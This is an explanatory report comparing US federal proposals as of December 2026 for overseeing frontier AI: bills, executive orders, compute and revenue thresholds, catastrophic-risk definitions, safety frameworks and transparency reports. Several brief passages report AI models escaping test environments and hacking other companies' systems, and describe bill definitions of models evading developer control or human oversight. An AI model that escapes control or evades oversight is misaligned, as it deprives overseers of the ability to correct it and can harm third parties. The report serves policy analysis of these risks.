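# Federal proposals for overseeing frontier AI in the United States: monitoring, incident reporting and model-weight security compared

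## The proposals and where each one stands

As of 6 December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the bills on what the federal government should demand of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. The existing measures were an executive order from June, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and three state laws. The number of bills and drafts was growing, and they are hard to follow because one bill circulates in two quite different versions, newspapers call unfiled drafts "bills", and two government bodies have almost the same name.

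### Frontier models, their weights and CAISI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that its developer trained with more computing power than a legal threshold. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run continuously for about four months to reach it. Only a company with a very large data centre can train a model on that scale, so the threshold covers a handful of developers and leaves out the rest of the software industry, which is much of its appeal to lawmakers.

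Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's output is good. The weights are easy to copy, even though they are expensive to produce. Someone who steals them can run the model on other hardware, train away its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. So plans for overseeing these models tend to address theft as well as the models' behaviour.

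Lawmakers single out frontier models because they expect the worst dangers to appear there first. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, lists these dangers in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They include AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, automated self-improvement, and agents that escape the environments where developers test them. Such escapes have already happened. After the incidents of summer 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in her office's release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their "models break out of test environments and hack other companies'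 systems".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models for the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute through executive action rather than a statute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has worked through agreements with developers. Much of the argument in Congress is about whether to give CAISI, or a new regulator alongside it, binding authority over companies.

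### Drafts, bills, laws and orders

A discussion draft is legislative text that members of Congress circulate to collect comments. It has no bill number, no committee has to consider it, and its drafters can change any line at any time. An outline is less definite, since it only summarizes what the text will eventually contain.

When a member of Congress introduces a bill, it gets a number, starting with H.R. in the House of Representatives or S. in the Senate, and goes to one or more committees. Most bills go no further. For a bill to become law, both chambers must pass the same text. The president must then accept it, or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

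An executive order is the president's written instruction to the agencies he runs. It needs no vote, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. But a president cannot use one to create a crime or impose a new duty on a private company unless an existing statute gives him that power. In his June order on AI, for example, President Trump addressed AI-assisted crime by telling the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions under three existing statutes. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a briefing on the order, concludes that federal leverage "rests on incentives and partnership rather than compulsion".

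Companies and individual senators have also published blueprints and principles. These have no legal force, but they matter because members of Congress may turn them into bills.

### From September 2025 to December 2026

The oldest federal bill in the comparison is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut). It would put the Energy Department in charge of evaluating advanced models. States moved faster than Congress, with California enacting a law on frontier developers that same month, New York following in December, and Illinois joining them since. Preemption, or whether a federal law should override such state laws, has been an issue for nearly every later proposal.

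On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The order's section on frontier models gives three departments 60 days to act: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the plan was for developers to voluntarily give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before release.

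This may no longer be fully voluntary. By mid-October, Conner (2026) was describing the administration's arrangements in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The executive branch's policy is therefore harder to compare with the bills than it looks, because the practice seems to differ from the public order.

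Three more proposals date from the same month: a policy blueprint from OpenAI, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower measure from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. As of early September, LegiScan had recorded no further action.

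Senate negotiators from both parties were drafting their own bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. In December, reporters still did not count it among the leading bills.

Two proposals published in October have not been introduced as bills. On October 7, Cantwell published six principles for overseeing frontier AI, under which NIST would write the safety standards. In mid-October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress.

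On 19 November, Jacobs, Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Beyer said at the time that they were still taking advice on the text. A discussion draft followed in early December. By then, Trahan had released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced that he was introducing the MONITOR Act, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

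Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, count SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER text as the three serious frontier AI bills on the table. All three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, which the newsletter calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. (SAFE, strictly, is still a draft.)

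They also describe SAFE as the only bipartisan one of the three, which is correct if the FRONTIER Act means the revised text. LegiScan correctly lists three Republican sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, but they signed the July version. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan has said that she is still talking to him. A December news story that mentions "the FRONTIER Act" may therefore mean either the July bill, which has an official number, or the revised text.

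### The White House's SI Force

"SI" stands for Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the older term and announced it through the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Dirty Static's *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026), the order is number 14434 and defines Super Intelligence by reference to the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. The order does not change any agency's powers over AI.

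The White House announced its accord with industry on the same day. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

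Five days later, on 4 October, Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes the post, which gave the group the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report.

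The group has little legal authority behind it. The Associated Press report mentions no statute or executive order establishing it, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted a day after the announcement that Trump had not said what powers it would have. A president can organise his own officials in this way without asking Congress, but doing so cannot give them authority over private companies beyond what statutes provide. The leaders keep the powers of their own offices, and Ferguson's commission can bring enforcement cases under consumer protection and competition law, though as a group their role is to coordinate. Dirty Static, a small site drawing on trade press, reports that the SI Force has no enforcement power of its own, and nothing in the better-known outlets' coverage contradicts that.

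The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock that runs out on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. They divided the rest of the work: Michael is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early of trouble, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

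Its most concrete result so far came in early December. The September accord contained four commitments but no dates. After a meeting with the Force, the six companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for carrying them out, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are still voluntary, though Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

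The Justice Department has a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, covered its launch in early November. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI under existing law, and it serves as the department's contact with Clayton's SI Force. Unlike the SI Force, the Justice Department's lawyers can take someone to court.

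### Sponsors and status on 6 December 2026

The table lists the federal proposals by date, along with the two White House measures already in effect. Where the table has a dash, this report makes no claim either way.

| Proposal | Put forward by | Date | Status | Responsible agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Introduced, not passed | Energy Department |
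| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | 2 June 2026 | In effect | Treasury, NSA and CISA, among others |
| OpenAI's blueprint | OpenAI | June 2026 | Company proposal | — |
| Great American AI Act | — | June 2026 | Discussion draft | — |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Rep. Moran (R) | June 2026 | Not passed | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), with four others | 23 July 2026 | Introduced, not passed | — |
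| Senate negotiators' draft | Senators of both parties | September 2026 | Draft | — |
| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | 29 September 2026 | In effect, voluntary | SI Force |
| Cantwell's principles | Sen. Cantwell (D) | 7 October 2026 | Principles only | NIST |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Leaked October 2026 | Company proposal | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Outline 19 November 2026, text early December | Discussion draft | Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
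| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Rep. Trahan (D) | Public by early December 2026 | Revised text, not passed | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

### What happens to them in January 2027

The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed both chambers by then will lapse, including S. 2938, H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December 2026. Congressional leaders sometimes attach stalled measures to larger bills in the last weeks of a session, but a full regulatory scheme for frontier AI would be hard to pass that way.

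If a bill dies when this Congress ends, a sponsor who is still in office can introduce the same text in the next one. The bill gets a new number, its supporters have to sign on again, and the committees start over. It seems sensible to read the December texts as opening positions for 2027. The SAFE draft is unaffected because nobody has introduced it yet. The executive order, the accord and the SI Force also continue, because none of them depends on Congress.

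Committee leadership will change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. The majority party picks the chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a former chair, is the natural candidate to lead it again. If she does, her preference for standards written by NIST will matter much more than it did in October. Obernolte will move into the minority.

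Even so, Democrats could not pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump will still be able to veto them. His administration has so far preferred making agreements with companies to regulating them. Maloy's support for SAFE and Trahan's unfinished talks with Obernolte therefore probably improve a bill's chances of becoming law more than another dozen Democratic sponsors would.

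## Which developers, models and risks are covered

The July FRONTIER text sorts AI developers into three tiers. It is a good starting point because it combines a computing-power threshold with revenue and spending tests, and most of the other proposals use some mix of these criteria.

### The three tiers of the July FRONTIER text

The lowest tier depends only on how much computation is used in training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it has not released the model and has no revenue.

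A "large frontier developer" must also have had both more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large frontier developer", the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and both must again be met. The 36-month window moves forward on the first day of every month.

Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verifier.

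The spending test covers money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The definition does not list the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be one of an AI company's largest expenses.

Both money tests include a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control. This should stop a wealthy group from avoiding the tests by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, includes a lab's grandparent company but not its direct parent. The sponsors could fix this with one word, though a court would probably interpret the definition to include direct parents anyway.

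### How to estimate training compute

Engineers estimate the computing power behind a language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. To process one token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. To learn from that token, the training software then works backwards through the model and calculates how each weight should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per weight, which brings the total to six per weight for each token.

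Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, and for these the rule counts only the active ones. Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is 20% over the threshold. If the developer stopped training at 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

But the July text also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scored. Suppose the developer has the 30-trillion-token model write 5 trillion tokens of attempts, then trains it on all of them. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 5 × 10^24 in total. Training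 on them takes six, or 1.5 × 10^25. These additions bring the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which puts its developer in the lowest tier.

The bill's definition of a frontier model includes no method for counting operations, so it is unclear whether writing the attempts counts as training. The model in this example exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations either way. A developer whose total was closer to the threshold would have to guess, and the cautious choice would be to assume that the law applies.

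It is also unclear how the Great American AI Act would treat a company that fine-tunes another company's model. The June discussion draft counted changes that "the developer of such model" made to it. The July version counts the original training run and changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, which the sponsors may not have intended, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a downloaded frontier model could itself become a frontier developer.

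### Two invented developers

Suppose a startup called Larch trained the 1.2 × 10^26 model above and has spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years, but earned only $30 million in revenue over that period. Larch is in the lowest tier. It must publish a report when it releases its model and report incidents, but it does not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor, because its revenue is too low.

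Sedge, the AI division of a retail group, has trained a similar model. The group took in $60 billion over 36 months, mostly from selling groceries, and spent $6 billion on AI. If the group counts as Sedge's affiliate, Sedge is a large frontier developer. It misses the top tier only because the AI spending is too low, since the group's revenue is far above the figure required. If that spending reaches $10 billion for the 36 months before 1 March, Sedge becomes a very large developer on that day.

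Larch's result is a little odd, because a company can spend billions building a very capable model and avoid most of the bill's duties if it has no customers yet.

### Where the other proposals draw the line

The July text is still tougher on Larch than the June draft, which Obernolte and Trahan titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft did not count a company as a frontier developer if its revenue in the previous calendar year was $50 million or less, whatever it had trained. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the state laws had no such revenue floor for frontier developers. The July text dropped the floor. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups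 with improving the bill between the two versions.

For some companies, though, the July text is looser. The June draft defined a large developer by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million in the previous year. A company that trained a frontier model, earned $600 million a year and spent $300 million on AI over three years would have been a large developer under the June draft but would be in the lowest tier under the July text.

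S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. OpenAI's blueprint would probably use that threshold too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint as a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives 10^26 as the threshold in recent state laws.

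Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a lower threshold. It would cover companies whose models need more than 10^25 operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Larch has almost no revenue, but it would face the full set of duties because it spends about $1.3 billion a year.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could endanger national security or public safety, rather than setting a numerical threshold itself. The department would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight or helping someone build a biological weapon. The bill would also explicitly cover companies that modify other developers'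 models if Commerce determines that their changes took the model over a threshold.

| Proposal | Computing power | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | — |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year; above $500 million for "large" |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, lowest tier | More than 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, large | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
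| FRONTIER Act, July text, very large | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce sets the thresholds | Commerce sets the thresholds |

As before, a dash means no claim either way. The table leaves out SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER text. These are separate texts from the end of the year, and the July figures may not apply to them.

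### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of the July text depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's safety framework has to address that risk, and the Commerce Secretary must find that it is imminent before suspending a model.

The definition first requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. (The sponsors' summary says "50+", but exactly 50 would not qualify.) Property includes intangible property, but not the value of shares. If a cyberattack did $300 million of damage to a company and reduced its stock market value by $20 billion, only the $300 million would count.

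A catastrophic risk can exist before anyone has been hurt, because the definition concerns a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will materially contribute to harm on this scale. It covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a model that has never left the company can present a catastrophic risk.

The harm must also come from a single incident. Suppose criminals use a model to run a fully automated scam that takes $3,000 each from 400,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The scam would pass this test if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but not if each theft counts separately. The bill does not define "incident", so a regulator or court would have to decide. The June draft did not have this condition, so the scam would clearly have met its damage figure.

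Finally, the incident has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- **Helping with weapons.** The model gives assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- **Acting without human oversight.** The model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
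- **Evading control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The July text adds "cyber" to the weapons item, which closes a serious gap. The June draft listed only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, a hacker could direct a model step by step as it writes software to disable hospital computers, causing more than 50 patients to die. The item on unsupervised conduct would not apply because the hacker supervised the model throughout, and the model never evaded anyone's control. The June definition would therefore not have covered this disaster. The July definition does if the software is a cyber weapon and the model's help was not publicly available.

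The July text keeps the June draft's exemption for lawful activity of the federal government and adds two more. The first covers information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

These conditions exclude gradual harms such as job losses, however large, because those harms do not come from one incident. That seems reasonable for a law about disasters, but "catastrophic" covers less in the bill than it does in ordinary speech.

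### Is computing power the right test?

Critics usually object that these thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Computing is only a rough guide to ability, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities with less of it. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year and half as many next year. The later model could do the same harm, but at 8 × 10^25 operations its developer would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act.

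Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below even Anthropic's threshold, yet the model may still be able to do much of what the larger one can. Neither threshold accounts for how long a model works on a problem after training, although more time can make it considerably more capable.

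In its 2025 endorsement of California's law, Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. By June 2026, it was proposing a compute threshold one-tenth as high, and it suggested adding a capability threshold later as training gets cheaper. SB 3261, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, includes a finding about future models from smaller companies.

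The best defense of computing thresholds is that a developer can work out its total from its training plan, before it has a model to test, so both the developer and the regulator know early which rules apply. Capabilities become clear only after testing, and companies can argue about the results for months. Moran's bill shows the problem with the alternative, since no company can tell from its text whether it would have to comply.

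Defenders of the threshold can also argue that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models. If so, the government will hear about a dangerous ability from a big developer before a small one can reproduce it cheaply. This fits Obernolte's statement that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. I think this is a decent argument for starting with the largest developers.

 

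But the warning would not put any duty on the small developer when its cheaper copy arrives.

Lowering the threshold brings the opposite complaint. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which also uses 10^25, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point if computing power is the only test, because the cluster of 10,000 chips that needs about four months to reach 10^26 operations reaches 10^25 in 12 days. But the financial tests in Anthropic's June framework would still exclude most startups, so his objection is strong only if the October bill weakened or dropped those tests.

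Another problem with the July FRONTIER text is that the regulator could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set them so that they cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances could make a model below the 10^26 threshold dangerous, but an Under Secretary who concluded that the threshold was too high would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it.

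There is a case for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. As computing gets cheaper, 10^26 operations will become ordinary, and a threshold that couldn't be raised would cover more and more companies with harmless products. A power to lower it, however, would let one official extend federal regulation to thousands of small firms, the outcome Sacks fears. Congress could reduce that danger by allowing a lower threshold only for companies above a set level of revenue or spending, much as Anthropic's framework does. That would still leave out a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, and of the proposals in the table, only Moran's gives the government a clear way to cover one.

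## What developers must publish

The July FRONTIER text would require developers to publish two kinds of document: a safety framework, which explains how a company handles catastrophic risk across all its frontier models, and a transparency report on each model it releases. Of the two invented companies above, Sedge (the retailer) would have to publish both, and Larch (the startup) only the reports.

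Both documents come from state law. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's versions closely tracked those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The July text keeps both.

### The safety framework

Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer has a year from enactment to publish its framework, or 90 days from when it first counts as large, if that is later. The framework has to cover all of its frontier models and explain how the company:

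- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and checks each model against them
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally
- brings in third parties to assess the risk and the safeguards
- draws on widely accepted national, international and industry practices
- protects its model weights from tampering and theft
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
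- keeps the framework up to date and makes sure its own staff follow it

The company must also follow its own framework. Suppose Sedge promises in its framework not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until outside specialists have spent four weeks trying to get past the model's safeguards. If Sedge released such a model after two weeks of testing, it would break federal law, even if nobody misused the model.

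But Sedge could shorten its testing period from four weeks to one. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may rewrite it at any time. If a change is "material" (significant), the developer has 30 days afterwards to publish a justification. So Sedge could make the change on 1 March, release the model on 9 March and publish its justification on 31 March. No regulator has to approve the change first, and the bill sets no standard for how convincing the justification must be.

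The main restraint on this is a federal minimum. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every item in the list above, and must then review them at least yearly. How much they restrain a company depends on the Under Secretary. The text seems to allow a weak requirement that Sedge state some testing period for dangerous models, or a strong one that it test them for at least four weeks.

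The bill has a drafting gap. Its penalties apply to violations of section 4, which lists what a framework must contain, but that list omits the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, which are in section 3. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes frameworks as having to conform to those requirements, and a court would probably agree, since the requirements would otherwise have very little effect. However, a company facing penalties would certainly point out the omission.

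The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to be vague. Sedge would be less likely to violate its framework if it promised "appropriate" testing rather than four weeks of testing. The yearly audit would not help much, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Releasing a model means making it available to third parties, but giving it to an outside organization mainly for testing does not count.

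About half of the report is basic product information: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses and any restrictions on them. In the rest, the developer must list each assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework, give the results, say how far third parties took part and describe any other steps it took under the framework. The bill asks for a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare companies' reports automatically.

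The reporting rule does not require a model to pass any test before release. A developer could disclose that its model did alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge and release the model at the same time. That might violate the company's own framework, but it would satisfy the reporting rule.

A company like Larch could publish a report that contains almost nothing about safety. The bill requires developers to report the assessments they carried out under their frameworks, but Larch does not need to have a framework. It would have to list the languages its model supports but apparently would not have to disclose whether anyone had checked if the model could help build a weapon. It would also have to state how far third parties took part in assessing the model, but it could answer that none did. The sponsors may not have intended this, since the bill requires the report from every frontier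 developer.

It can also be hard to tell when a new report is due. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. If Larch let its chat model operate customers' computers, it would probably owe a new report. If Larch instead made the model much better at hacking through further training, the deployment would not change, so Larch would owe a report only if the result counted as a "new" model, a term the bill does not define. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could clear this up.

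A developer can postpone publication if it releases a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". Wanting to keep a product secret from competitors would not qualify. The developer must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential release begins, and must publish it once it releases the model without those obligations. Suppose Larch gives its model to a few electricity companies on 1 May so that they can find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. Larch must send the report to the Under Secretary by 1 May, but it doesn't have to publish it until it opens the model to everyone, perhaps in August. The delay has no maximum length, so Larch would not have to publish at all if it never opened the model.

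The bill also bars a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in a transparency report on any subject the report has to cover. The ban on false impressions covers reports that mislead people without stating anything untrue. For example, if Larch ran ten tests, got a worrying result in one and described the other nine as its testing programme, the report would break the rule even if every sentence in it were accurate.

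Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The exemption may be meant to protect simplifications, such as when a company rounds a score or describes a sensitive result in general terms, knowing that its wording is inexact. Otherwise it looks redundant, because people who knowingly say something inaccurate are rarely acting in good faith.

The ban does not cover the framework, but a company that describes a safeguard it does not use is already failing to comply with its framework. The ban also does not cover the published justification for changing a framework, which is a larger gap. For example, Sedge could cut its testing period to beat a competitor and tell the public that better methods had made the extra weeks unnecessary, without violating the ban.

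### Redactions

Some of what these documents cover would be dangerous to publish. Suppose that one page of Sedge's report lists the laboratory procedures its model explained correctly and describes the filter that normally blocks such answers. A would-be attacker would find both useful. Under the July text, Sedge could handle the page like this:

1. Sedge checks that it has a permitted reason to redact. It may protect its trade secrets, its risk-prevention mechanisms or its cybersecurity. It may also protect public safety or national security, or comply with federal or state law. The filter is a risk-prevention mechanism, and the list of procedures is a matter of public safety.
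2. It publishes the report without the page, and states what kind of material it removed and why.
3. It sends the Under Secretary a complete copy.
4. It keeps the removed material for at least five years from the date of publication.

The same procedure applies to the framework.

The reasons for withholding information are broad. OpenAI's June blueprint has a similar list, which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticised as "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She objects that the same company would write the framework and the report and decide what to withhold from both. She argues that for such a rule to work, Congress would need to specify what each document contains, how often it is due and where the company files it. The regulator would also need a confidential full copy, and someone would have to settle disputes over redactions.

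The July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced a month after Khan wrote, matches her list fairly well. It specifies contents and timing and gives the regulator the full copy, but it names no one to settle disputes. The Under Secretary "may" issue regulations on redactions, including standards for justifying them, and could presumably use those regulations to create a way to challenge a redaction. Without them, the remedy for an unjustified redaction would be a lawsuit. Someone outside the government would have only the company's explanation, and could not tell whether the redacted page described a filter or an embarrassing test result.

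### Who writes the safety rules

The proposals disagree more sharply about who decides how safe a model has to be than about disclosure. Under one approach, each company writes its own thresholds and safeguards, publishes them and is accountable for following them. Under the other, a government body writes standards that every company must meet, whatever its own framework says.

OpenAI's blueprint is close to the first approach. It leaves companies to design their own evaluations and safeguards and describe them in public frameworks, although OpenAI writes that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". The blueprint would require these frameworks to cover somewhat more than the July text does. Companies would have to explain why any remaining risk is acceptable and report how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development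 of better AI.

The July text gives the government a larger role, because its minimum requirements would be binding regulations. Companies would still write the rules, but only within limits that the Under Secretary sets.

SAFE goes further than the July text. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill outlined in November would make safety frameworks mandatory and also create federal safety requirements for frontier AI. Companies would still write the frameworks, but the government would decide what counts as safe enough. Jacobs said the aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". How much SAFE differs from the July text will depend on how specific the federal requirements are. The two could have similar effects in practice if the Under Secretary applied the July text strictly and the regulator applied SAFE cautiously.

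Anthropic's June framework also belongs on the government side. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's approach to aircraft, with tests for models and a government that can block or reverse the release of any that fail. Such a regime would make little sense if the company alone decided what counts as failing. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is a separate text and may divide the work differently.

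MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER text are harder to place, but they probably fall somewhere between the July text and SAFE. Their position depends on whether their regulators could impose a particular safeguard on a company that had not chosen it. Both would create a new regulator, but that does not distinguish them from the July text, which would create one too.

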